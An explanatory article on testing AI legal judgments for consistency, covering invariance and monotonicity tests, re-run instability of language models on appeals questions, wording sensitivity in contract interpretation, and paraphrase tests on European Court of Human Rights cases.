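# How AI legal judgments respond to legally irrelevant changes in a case

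## What is an invariance test of an AI legal judgment, and what can it prove?

An invariance test of an AI legal judgment checks whether an AI system gives the same verdict after a tester changes something in the case that is irrelevant under the governing law, such as the defendant's name or the order of the facts in the file. Such a change is an *irrelevant edit*. A system that gives the same verdict before and after the edit is *invariant* under it, and the *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. The method comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers who cannot check the result of any single run of a program check whether a known relation holds between several runs. It is similarly useful in law because the tester does not need to know the right verdict.

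Most of the systems tested are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers give them two different tasks. In *legal judgment prediction*, the model reads a description of a case and predicts what the court decided. An *AI adjudicator*, or AI judge, reads the same description and decides the case itself. The instructions for the two tasks can look nearly alike, but the answers are judged by different standards. A prediction is right if it matches what the court did, whatever the court's reasons. If the judges in some district really were harsher on defendants with foreign names, an accurate predictor would have to consider the name, and a prediction that changed with the name might correctly forecast a bad practice. The same change would be an error for an AI adjudicator, because its task is to apply the law.

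Courts and arbitration bodies so far use AI mainly to assist, and people keep the final decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) committed the judges of England and Wales to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". In the United States, researchers approached 502 federal judges for a survey, and 112 answered. More than 60% of those who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Arbitration has gone further, and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a tool that analyses the issues and drafts a proposed award in two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator then revises the draft, which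 the parties never see, and issues the award. However, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI, according to *Judge Dread?* (2026) by the legal scholar Oisin Suttle.

An AI-drafted award already states who wins, so an invariance test designed for AI adjudicators applies to it as well. Human review is a weak substitute for the test because the arbitrator sees only one version of the case and cannot tell from it whether the draft would have favored the other side if a party's name were different.

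### Why verdicts are hard to mark

Many legal questions have no answer key against which to mark an AI's judgment. The decision of the court that heard the case is an imperfect substitute, because appeal courts overturn trial courts and appeal judges disagree with one another. To test AI judges on contested questions, Suttle and his co-author David Lillis used decisions with at least one dissenting judgment from the Irish Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the US federal courts of appeals. In each of these *hard cases*, judges reached different conclusions from the same facts and law. A model that sides with the dissent has not necessarily made a mistake, so counting how often it matches the recorded outcome cannot establish whether its judgments are correct.

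Bail decisions are hard to assess for a different reason. If a judge releases a defendant, later events show whether the defendant commits another offence before trial, but if the judge refuses, nobody learns what the defendant would have done, so the record cannot show that a refusal was mistaken. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such unobserved outcomes as one reason why legal decisions, whether by humans or AI, are hard to assess. They add that people may disagree about the right decision, especially once they care about fairness as well as accuracy.

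### From related cases to related answers

Fluri and colleagues, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, proposed a way to test a model's answers without knowing which are correct. The tester checks whether several answers could all be right together.

Let $f$ be the model and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the inputs. Each input has a true answer, $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, which exists although nobody knows it. The tester needs two relations that a person can check: a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between answers, such that whenever $P$ holds of the inputs, $Q$ must hold of their true answers. The model is consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if, for all inputs,

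$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

Suppose the tester finds inputs that satisfy $P$, but the model's outputs violate $Q$. Since the true answers to those inputs satisfy $Q$, at least one output must be wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing any of the true answers. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a football forecast. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the tester can know this before any match is played.

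Invariance is the simplest case. $P$ holds when two case files differ only by a legally irrelevant edit, and $Q$ requires the two verdicts to be equal. For *monotonicity*, $P$ holds when the second file is the first with a legally relevant change that counts against the defendant, and $Q$ requires the second verdict to be at least as severe as the first. The lawyers who set a monotonicity test need to agree only that, for example, a defendant with an extra conviction is no better a candidate for bail than the same defendant without it, not on whether either should get bail. Fluri and colleagues tried both rules on legal material. They reworded the facts of human-rights cases to test invariance and altered defendants' criminal records in bail decisions to test monotonicity.

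That study was mainly about models that outperform everyone who might mark their answers, as chess programs already do, and it used law as a stand-in. The rules of chess fix some relations that any amateur can verify. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. But Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored certain positions. When two estimates differ that much, an amateur can tell that at least one is badly wrong without being able to evaluate the position. The study included legal verdicts because no one can reliably mark them either, and the argument does not depend on the models being better than judges.

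### One theft, edited

An invented case shows how the relations work. Suppose a statute makes theft of property worth less than $1,000 a misdemeanour (a lesser offence) and theft of property worth $1,000 or more a felony. The file records that on 3 March a camera filmed Daniel Reed, a warehouse worker, carrying a laptop worth $900 out of his employer's stockroom in his bag, and that he sold the laptop on 4 March and kept the money. An AI adjudicator finds him guilty of misdemeanour theft. The tester then prepares new versions of the case, each with one change.

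| Change to the file | Kind of edit | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Reed becomes Marcus Hill | Irrelevant | Stay at misdemeanour theft |
| The file opens with the sale and goes back to the stockroom, with every date kept | Irrelevant | Stay at misdemeanour theft |
| The laptop is worth $1,100 | Material | Move to felony theft |

A *material edit* changes a fact that the law gives weight to, so the right verdict may change too. The amount of text an edit changes doesn't determine whether it is material. Reordering the facts changes the whole file but should not affect the verdict, while the new price changes only a few characters but should turn a misdemeanour into a felony.

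Even in so small a case, a tester must take care when deciding whether an edit is legally irrelevant. If the reordered version dropped its dates, so that a reader could no longer tell whether Reed sold the laptop before or after he took it, the tester would have changed the facts. A paraphrase that replaced "carried out" with "borrowed" would be worse, because it suggests that Reed meant to return the laptop, and intent is an element of theft. Whether an edit is irrelevant also depends on which output the tester compares. Raising the price from $900 to $950 is irrelevant to the verdict because the offence remains a misdemeanour, but it could properly affect the sentence if the judge has discretion and the value of the goods is a factor.

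*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts a long list of edits to criminal cases into these two kinds, which it calls label-preserving and label-changing. It treats reordered descriptions, synonyms and changes to the defendant's gender or wealth as irrelevant. It treats a crossed amount threshold, a change from intentional to negligent conduct, and self-defence as material. A defendant's unrelated earlier behaviour should make no difference, but recidivism should where the statute provides for it. No general list of irrelevant facts is therefore enough, and someone who knows the governing law has to decide what is irrelevant for each rule and each charge.

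### What a violation proves

Suppose the adjudicator convicts Reed and acquits Hill on otherwise identical files. This pair is a *violation*. It proves that the model made a mistake, but not which verdict is wrong. If the evidence proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the acquittal is wrong; otherwise, the conviction is. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the two is wrong, but if the outputs are sentences of six and fourteen months, both may be wrong.

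Testing many pairs gives a lower bound on the model's error rate. When the two verdicts in a pair differ, at least one is wrong, so if verdicts flip in a share $r$ of the pairs, at least $r/2$ of all the verdicts are wrong. A flip rate of 10% therefore means that at least 5% of the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate may be far higher, because the test does not detect cases where the model gives the same wrong verdict on both versions.

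This proof rests on two assumptions, both open to challenge. The first is that the edit really is irrelevant. Fluri and colleagues chose rules that should hold without exception, so that every violation would be a genuine fault, even if this meant finding fewer. But they used a language model to write their paraphrases, and although they checked these by hand, they concede that they may have missed some faulty ones. If a faulty paraphrase changes the case, a different judgment may be correct.

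The other assumption, that a true answer exists, is doubtful in hard cases. If the law leaves an appeal court free to go either way on some point, a ruling for the claimant and a ruling for the defendant may each be defensible, and a model that gives one to Reed and the other to Hill may not have misapplied the law in either case. The two rulings are still objectionable as a pair. Chen and colleagues base their tests on the principle that courts should treat similar cases alike and distinguish cases only for legal reasons, and a difference of name is not a legal reason. In a hard case, a flip is therefore better evidence of arbitrariness than of a mistaken verdict, and the error floor of $r/2$ applies only to cases that have one right answer.

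### What a pass leaves open

A model that never changes its judgment in an invariance test may still be inconsistent, partly because failures may be rare. Fluri and colleagues compared the chess engine Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards for 200,000 random positions without pawns. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of positions. A test of 500 positions would be expected to find fewer than one such failure, and might find none. When the researchers used an algorithm that steered positions towards inconsistency, they found up to nine times as many failures at some thresholds. A legal test with a few hundred cases and randomly chosen edits could likewise miss rare failures.

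There is also a cheap way to pass. An adjudicator that convicts everyone is perfectly invariant: change the name, reorder the facts, and the verdict stays. It satisfies monotonicity too, since it never becomes more lenient as the case gets worse. Ignoring the file altogether is enough to earn full marks. For this reason Chen and colleagues pair the two kinds of edit and score each separately. Writing $\tau(x)$ for the edited version of case $x$, they define

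$$\mathrm{Inv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}\{f(x) = f(\tau(x))\}\right], \qquad \mathrm{Align}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}\{f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)\}\right].$$

The function $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. $\mathrm{Inv}$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same after irrelevant edits, or one minus the flip rate. $\mathrm{Align}$ is the share of verdicts that change after material edits that should change them. Four hypothetical adjudicators, who decide only whether a proven theft is a misdemeanour or a felony, illustrate what these scores can and cannot distinguish.

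| Adjudicator | Inv | Align | Right answers on the $900 and $1,100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the statute | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Always answers "felony" | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 on average |
| Swaps the two offences | 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

Material edits expose the adjudicator that always answers "felony", but not the one that swaps the offences, because $\mathrm{Align}$ counts any change of verdict, even to the wrong one. A monotonicity test catches the second adjudicator, since its verdict becomes more lenient as the theft grows. Chen and colleagues also score whether the model picks the correct statute, which catches it too but requires knowing the correct answer. An adjudicator that set the threshold at $1,050 would pass every check in this example and still convict a defendant of the wrong offence for stealing a laptop worth $1,020.

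Raising the laptop's price should move Reed from misdemeanour to felony only if he is guilty, so a tester who makes this material edit must already know that he is. If he had a good defence, such as an honest belief that the laptop was his, he should be acquitted at either price, and a model that acquitted him both times would be correct. A tester who makes an irrelevant edit, such as changing Reed's name, doesn't need to know whether he is guilty, because the name should make no difference either way. Testers can therefore use irrelevant edits on even the hardest appeals, but they have to limit material edits to cases in which everything except the edited fact is clear. Monotonicity tests fall between the two. They change a material fact, but the tester doesn't need to know whether Reed has a defence, because a more expensive laptop should never lead to a lighter verdict.

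Finally, a violation does not identify its cause. If the adjudicator convicts Reed and acquits Hill, the change of name may not be the reason. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model might have convicted Reed on one submission of the identical file and acquitted him on the next. That inconsistency would make the model just as unfit to decide cases, but the name would not have caused it. To tell the two causes apart, the tester has to submit the unedited file more than once.

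## How much do AI legal answers vary when the case itself is left alone?

If a tester submits the same file twice and the verdict changes, the change comes from the system. The share of cases whose verdict changes between two identical submissions is the *re-run baseline*. Verdicts can also change when only the question at the end is reworded, for example from "Is the loss covered?" to "Do you agree that the loss is covered?" Researchers have measured the effect of re-runs on questions from American appeals, and the effect of rewording mainly on contract disputes.

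### Twenty runs of the same question

A language model writes its answer one word at a time. As *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) explains, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure then picks one. After the words "have a nice", for example, one OpenAI model gave "day" a probability of 47.7% and "weekend" 9.8%. If the procedure picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, two runs on the same input may diverge at the first word, and a long legal analysis gives them hundreds of later chances to diverge. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the procedure should always pick the most probable word, so the same input should produce the same text.

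On legal questions it does not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which a panel of three judges had split two to one. They left out very short decisions, which tend to turn on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out lawsuits under state law, because it differs from state to state. OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the strongest arguments for each side. The prompt told o1 to present both sides with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. It also told o1 to change the names of people and organisations, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. (The American cases that Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing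 and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used to test advocacy come from this set.)

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent every question 20 times to each of three models, with the temperature at 0 and the other available settings chosen to minimise randomness. The models first reasoned step by step, then answered a follow-up question about which of the two parties should prevail. The researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

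| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Share unstable (95% interval) | Flip rate between two runs that the counts allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% (± 2.7) | 1.1% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% (± 4.3) | 4.3% to 22.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% (± 4.4) | 5.0% to 26.5% |

The last column gives flip rates because the share of unstable questions doesn't show how often two answers to the same question disagree. When $k$ of the 20 answers favor one party, the share of pairs that disagree is $k(20-k)/190$, which is 10% for a 19 to 1 split and 53% for a 10 to 10 split. The low end of each range in the table is the flip rate if every unstable question split 19 to 1, and the high end is the rate if every one split 10 to 10. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had disproportionately many questions with only one or two answers that differed from the rest, so their flip rates are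 probably well below the top of their ranges.

The share of unstable questions also depends on how many times the researcher asks each one. If a model favors the weaker party in 5% of its runs on a question, twenty runs would include at least one such answer 64% of the time, but five runs would do so only 23% of the time. A study with five runs per question would therefore make the same model look steadier than a study with twenty. The flip rate between two runs does not depend on the number of repetitions in this way.

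OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, which makes its word choice partly random, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested it separately on 50 questions spread across the range of GPT-4o's stability. o1 was unstable on 14 of them, or 28% (±12 points). The researchers estimated only a 4% probability that o1 and GPT-4o are equally unstable. o1 was thus probably more stable than GPT-4o at temperature 0, so setting the temperature to 0 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable verdict.

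It is uncertain why answers vary at temperature 0, because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. One possible cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the same sum done in a different order can give a slightly different result. The companies may also spread requests over servers with different hardware, or split one request between processors whose load changes. These small differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and a different word early in an analysis can change the rest of it.

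### What unstable answers look like

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties, and judged none of the analyses unsound. They differed in how much weight they gave each argument. All three models were unstable on a question about commercial speech, where a restriction must be no more extensive than necessary to serve the state's interest. In some runs they upheld the restriction under this standard, and in others they found that it failed. These are hard cases, so both rulings may be defensible, but the losing party would have lost by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who settled a child custody question by tossing a coin and was later removed from the bench by the state's supreme court.

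The three models were unstable on largely different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions produced unstable answers from all three, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Question length mattered only for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was less stable on longer questions. A tester therefore can't reliably identify the risky cases by running a different model or by looking for long files.

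Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more stable than GPT-4o but no better at matching the court. GPT-4o sided with the court in 53.9% of its runs, Claude in 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 46.4%. The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers.

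Newer models can agree with one another on questions that divide people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 answers to essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation was open to interpretation, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the 26 models landed in or near the majority's reading. Only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the minority's. Grading an essay is not deciding a case, but the result is a reason for caution about treating agreement as a sign of correctness. An AI adjudicator that always picked the same side of an open question would look perfectly consistent when re-run, and the parties might never learn that the other reading was available.

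The four models in the American study date from 2024, so its percentages may not hold for the systems that courts might adopt in 2026. Finding the baseline of a current model requires a new measurement.

### The same contract, a different question

Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed using language models in contract disputes before most of this testing was done. Courts often have to decide what the words of a contract ordinarily mean. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, gives an example from the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, where the question was whether an insurance exclusion for "flood" covers only natural floods or also those that people cause. Judges usually turn to dictionaries and rules of interpretation, and *Generative Interpretation* proposed that they consult models as well. Models have processed enormous amounts of ordinary writing, so their predictions may reflect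 common usage better than one judge's choice of dictionary. They can also take in the whole contract and the surrounding evidence cheaply, and indicate how ambiguous a clause is. Arbel and Hoffman argued that this approach was already good enough for many cases in which courts now use costlier methods, but they wanted models to assist judges, not to have the final say.

One of Arbel and Hoffman's case studies was a prenuptial agreement whose terms depended on when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". They asked which date counts if a spouse files a petition, withdraws it and files another years later. OpenAI's Davinci-003 model gave the answer "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Because they read these probabilities directly, their results avoid the random choice of words that can make a single chatbot answer unstable. The figures do depend on the model and the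 phrasing of the question, and Arbel and Hoffman warned against taking such probabilities literally. The technology has also advanced since they did the work in 2023 and 2024, which Hoffman described as "so many generations ago" in the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, checked an interpretation in a criminal case by asking AI models the same question repeatedly. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and sentencing rules prescribe a harsher sentence if the offender "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The wording of the answers differed every time, but he found that they shared the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force. His check covered variation between runs, but not whether rewording the question would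 have changed that shared idea.

Jonathan Choi tested this in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), using five of Arbel and Hoffman's scenarios. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each and found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and methods of extracting their answers, according to Purushothama, Min and colleagues in *Prompting from the bench* (2025). With 2,000 versions of each scenario, one unlucky phrasing cannot explain the result. But five disputes are a small sample of contract law, and models may happen to be unusually sensitive on these five.

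Purushothama and colleagues instead tested a few wordings on many disputes. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, with each scenario worded nine ways. In one scenario, Steve's car policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages his GPS. The model has to judge whether ordinary English speakers would call the GPS an accessory, in which case the policy covers the loss. The researchers asked for "yes or no" and for "no or yes", whether the policyholder was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was, or was not, covered. They also offered the two answers as options A and B, in both orders. A "no" to "Is he not covered?" counts as "covered", so a consistent model would reach the same conclusion under all nine wordings. The researchers read each verdict from the probabilities the model gave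 to the first word of its answer, so random word choice did not cause the differences.

Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, the model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations. Tossing a fair coin for each answer would give about 8 unanimous results, but the models were not answering at random. A program that always answered "yes" or "A" would split five to four on every scenario, because its answer would mean "covered" under five of the wordings and "not covered" under the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model nearly matched this pattern. It answered "covered" in all 138 scenarios under the plain yes-or-no wording, and it split five to four on 129 of them across the nine wordings. Its verdicts evidently depended on the form of the question and hardly at all on the insurance claim.

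GPT-4 did much better. It was unanimous on only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it reached the same conclusion under at least eight of the nine wordings on 68 of them, and under at least seven on 125. Some of the wordings are also unfair to any reader. A judge is unlikely to ask whether a model disagrees with the statement that John is not covered, and the researchers concede that people find this hard to follow too. The four most troublesome wordings produced 67% of the answers that departed from a model's own majority, but even without them, the verdict was unanimous in only 33% of items. Changes that a judge might well make also had large effects. When the researchers changed "Do you agree that John is covered?" to "Do you agree that John is not covered?", the share of scenarios in which Llama's 70-billion-parameter model said John was covered changed by 44 percentage points.

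An unstable answer might still be useful if it were usually close to what people think the words mean. More than 1,300 native speakers of English had judged the same scenarios, about 30 for each. GPT-4, given the plain yes-or-no wording, came closest to their judgments. It matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered", but the researchers had chosen the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers. Some misses were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and she claims on insurance that covers water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did.

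These results count against the argument that training on a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a reliable guide to ordinary meaning. To test that argument, Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with no training beyond text prediction and basic instruction-following. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering, so the study doesn't settle how the strongest systems of 2026 would perform.

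### Can a court just fix the wording?

A court could try to remove the variation by fixing one model, one set of settings and one standard question, but Grimmelman and colleagues found this remedy inadequate. Although a fixed procedure gives similar results each time, every arbitrary choice in it makes it harder to argue that the result reflects what the words mean. The researchers compare a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions. They also re-examined Arbel and Hoffman's case studies, which they chose as the most careful of their kind, and found that the choice of model, the prompting strategy and technical details affected the results, often by enough to change the outcome of a case.

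A party can also try many phrasings in private and present the court with the one that favors its reading, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Setting a standard question in advance would prevent this, but any bias in the question's wording would then affect every case.

Kieffaber and his co-authors (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism of language models and propose using a classifier instead. They report that Arbitrus, the classifier they built, gave perfectly consistent answers across all wordings in a smaller version of Choi's test. They have a financial interest in the company that sells Arbitrus as an arbitrator. Consistency is also not enough to qualify a system as a judge, since a system that convicted everyone would be consistent too.

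### How to separate an edit from the noise

Suppose a tester submits 200 cases to an AI adjudicator, submits them again unchanged, and then submits them with the defendant's name changed. On the unchanged re-run, 12 verdicts (6%) flip, and after the name change, 18 (9%) flip. Without the re-run, the tester might have reported that changing the name changes 9% of verdicts. From these figures, the tester can attribute at most the 3-point difference to the name.

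Even that excess could easily be chance. If the two sets of flips are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{200}} \approx 0.026,$$

or about 2.6 points. A 95% interval for the excess therefore runs from about −2 to +8 points. The test shows little, and that includes showing little in the adjudicator's favor, since the data fit an effect of zero and an effect of 6 points about equally well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 1,200 cases.

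The two sets of flips are not independent, because they come from the same cases and both count changes from the same first run. A paired comparison takes this overlap into account. Each case has three verdicts, two on the original file and one on the edited file. If only two verdicts are possible, either all three agree or one differs from the other two. In the 12 cases that flipped on the re-run, the differing verdict came from one of the two original runs. Those runs had identical inputs, so each should account for about six of the 12 cases. The 18 flips after the edit include the roughly six cases in which the first run differed from the other two. In the remaining 12 or so, the edited file produced the differing verdict.

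| Odd verdict came from | Cases | Expected if the name made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| First run of the original file | 6 | 8 |
| Second run of the original file | 6 | 8 |
| Edited file | 12 | 8 |

If the name made no difference, the three runs would be interchangeable, so each would be the odd one out in about a third of the 24 cases. The edited file would then be the odd one out in 12 or more of them about 7% of the time by chance. The comparison that assumes independence puts the probability of an excess this large at about 13%. Comparing the runs case by case gives stronger evidence from the same 600 verdicts, though still too little to rely on.

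Flip rates can also miss a real effect, a problem that repeated sampling solves. Suppose an adjudicator convicts Daniel Reed in 60% of runs and, on an otherwise identical file, convicts Marcus Hill in 80%. Two runs of Reed's file disagree 48% of the time, because the chance of a conviction followed by an acquittal, or the reverse, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4. A run of Reed's file and a run of Hill's disagree only 44% of the time. The flip rate after the name change is lower than the re-run baseline, even though the new name raises the chance of conviction by 20 points, because the adjudicator is more consistent when it convicts 80% of the time than when it convicts 60%.

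A tester who runs each version of a case 20 times can compare the shares of convictions. For a single case, the standard error of the difference can be about 14 percentage points, so even a 20-point gap is weak evidence. Averaging over 200 such cases reduces the standard error to about 1 point. But the average detects an effect only if the edit pushes verdicts in one direction, as a name might if the adjudicator were harsher on some group. If the edit led to more convictions in some cases and fewer in others, the changes would cancel out. The tester would then have to examine how far the shares moved in each case.

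The full test takes 8,000 runs, fewer than the 10,000 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme made with each of their three main models. The tester should also repeat it with several wordings of the question, since an effect that appears under only one wording may come from the phrasing. The baseline has to use the same model, settings and cases as the runs with the edit. A tester who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's baseline to test Gemini 1.5 Pro could mistake ordinary instability for a reaction to the defendant's name.

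## Does rewording the facts or changing the parties' names change the verdict?

Researchers have tried both rewording the facts and changing the parties' names in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, published about 11,500 of the Court's cases, each with a list of facts and any articles of the Convention that the Court found the state had violated.

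### One reworded fact

Fluri and colleagues used cases of this kind for their 2023 paraphrasing test. Their model was a classifier that took the facts of a case and output the probability that the Court had found a violation. Legal-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text, turned each fact into a list of numbers. An attention layer then combined these lists, giving each fact a weight, and a final layer turned the result into a probability. The researchers trained only these last two layers. On the test cases, the classifier matched the Court's decision 81.6% of the time. It identified 93.3% of the real violations (its recall), and 81.4% of the violations it predicted were real (its precision).

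The researchers drew 500 test cases and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase individual facts. Each trial changed only one fact. In the random version of the experiment, they picked ten facts from each case and tried three paraphrases of each, for 30 trials per case. They skipped facts of fewer than 120 characters, which are hard to rephrase, and the opening fact, which is nearly the same in every case. In the targeted version, they picked the one fact with the largest attention weight and tried three paraphrases of it.

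Random paraphrases rarely mattered. The few predictions that flipped had all started close to 50%, where a tiny change is enough to flip them. Paraphrasing the most heavily weighted fact had a much larger effect, flipping the prediction in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation and in 7% of the cases where it had predicted one. Run-to-run variation cannot explain these flips, because a classifier of this kind gives the same probability whenever it reads the same text. But the percentages count cases, and each case had three paraphrases. If one successful paraphrase was enough for a case to count as flipped, a single paraphrase may have flipped as few as 17% of the "no violation" predictions.

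Models that judge which of two answers to a question is better also change their choice more often when they favored it only slightly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues that might bias such models and recorded the margin by which each model had favored its original choice. Each additional 0.1 of margin roughly halved the odds of a change. At that rate, an extra 0.5 of margin reduces the odds to about one fortieth.

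### Why the choice of fact mattered so much

The way the classifier combines facts accounts for much of the difference between the random and targeted results. In its simplest form, an attention layer represents a case as a weighted sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ stands for the numbers that represent fact $i$, and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. If a paraphrase changes $h_j$ to $h_j'$ and the weights stay the same, the representation of the whole case moves by $a_j(h_j' - h_j)$. The test cases have 45 facts on average, so a typical fact has a weight of about 2%, and even a clumsy paraphrase of it hardly affects the total. The same paraphrase of a fact with a weight of 40% would move the total 18 times as far.

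A network can give a large weight to a fact that does not matter in law. In a case in which police officers had beaten a man for several hours, Chalkidis and colleagues found that an earlier type of network gave high weights to the beating and the diagnosis of concussion, but also to the opening fact, which seems irrelevant. Fluri and colleagues excluded opening facts from their random test but mention no such rule for the targeted test. Some of the flips may therefore have come from rewording a sentence that looks much the same in every file.

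### Why most flips went towards "violation"

Fluri and colleagues read the lopsided result as a sign of a strong bias towards predicting violations, which the classifier's scores support. The Court found a violation in 66% of the test cases. Combined with the classifier's precision and recall, this implies that it predicted a violation in about three quarters of the test cases, including about 41% of those where the Court had found none. If the 500 sampled cases resembled the whole test set, the targeted results break down roughly as follows.

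| Prediction before the paraphrase | Cases | Matched the Court | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 380 | 310 | 27 |
| No violation | 120 | 100 | 60 |

About 20 of the "no violation" predictions were originally wrong, so at least 40 of the 60 flips in that row changed a prediction that matched the Court's decision to one that did not.

Chalkidis and colleagues put equal numbers of cases with and without violations in the training set, so an excess of violations there cannot explain the bias. The classifier may need something specific in the file to predict "no violation", such as a phrase common in cases that applicants lost, though the experiment did not test this. A paraphrase could remove the phrase, and the classifier would then predict a violation. Whatever the cause, an applicant's lawyer would have more to gain from rewording the key fact than the state's lawyer would.

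### Did the paraphrases keep the facts the same?

Fluri and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand, but the two versions of the experiment needed up to 16,500 of them. GPT-3.5-turbo was told to keep exactly the same information and formal style when paraphrasing, but a general instruction before the task also asked it to come up with "creative ideas and solutions".

The researchers published a sample of their paraphrasing. The original text describes two applicants with little money. The woman is unemployed for most of the year and earns money only by looking after holiday houses in the Bulgarian village of Sinemorets. The man sold inherited shares of several plots of land in another village for 1,200 levs (614 euros), and the couple bought a second-hand car. One paraphrase changed "the first applicant" to "the primary petitioner" and the car to "a used automobile". The people and the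 money are the same, and no court would decide the case differently because of these words.

However, the Court calls the people who bring cases before it "applicants", and the classifier was trained on thousands of cases written in that vocabulary. "Petitioner" is a term used in other courts, such as the US Supreme Court. A changed verdict after such a paraphrase is still an error, since the facts are the same, but the unfamiliar legal term may have caused it, and ordinary rewording might not have changed the verdict. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing paraphrases that keep the Court's terms with paraphrases that replace them. The difference matters less if the public will use the system, since people without a lawyer will rarely describe their cases in the Court's vocabulary.

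Two other edits in the sample slightly change the facts. In one version, "several" plots became "numerous" plots, and in a different version, the other village became a town. Neither edit is likely to matter here because the price stayed the same, but the passage evidently concerns how poor the applicants are, and "numerous" plots suggests more wealth. In a case that depended on the amount of land, changing "several" to "numerous" would be material.

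### The average wording and the worst wording

The random and targeted tests answer different questions. Let $T(x)$ be the set of all sound paraphrases of case $x$, and let $D$ be a distribution over them that describes how people would actually word the case. A random test estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\left[\mathbb{I}\{f(t(x)) \neq f(x)\}\right],$$

which is the chance that an ordinary rewording changes the verdict. A search for the worst paraphrase estimates

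$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{t \in T(x)} \mathbb{I}\{f(t(x)) \neq f(x)\}\right],$$

the share of cases in which some sound rewording, however unusual, changes the verdict.

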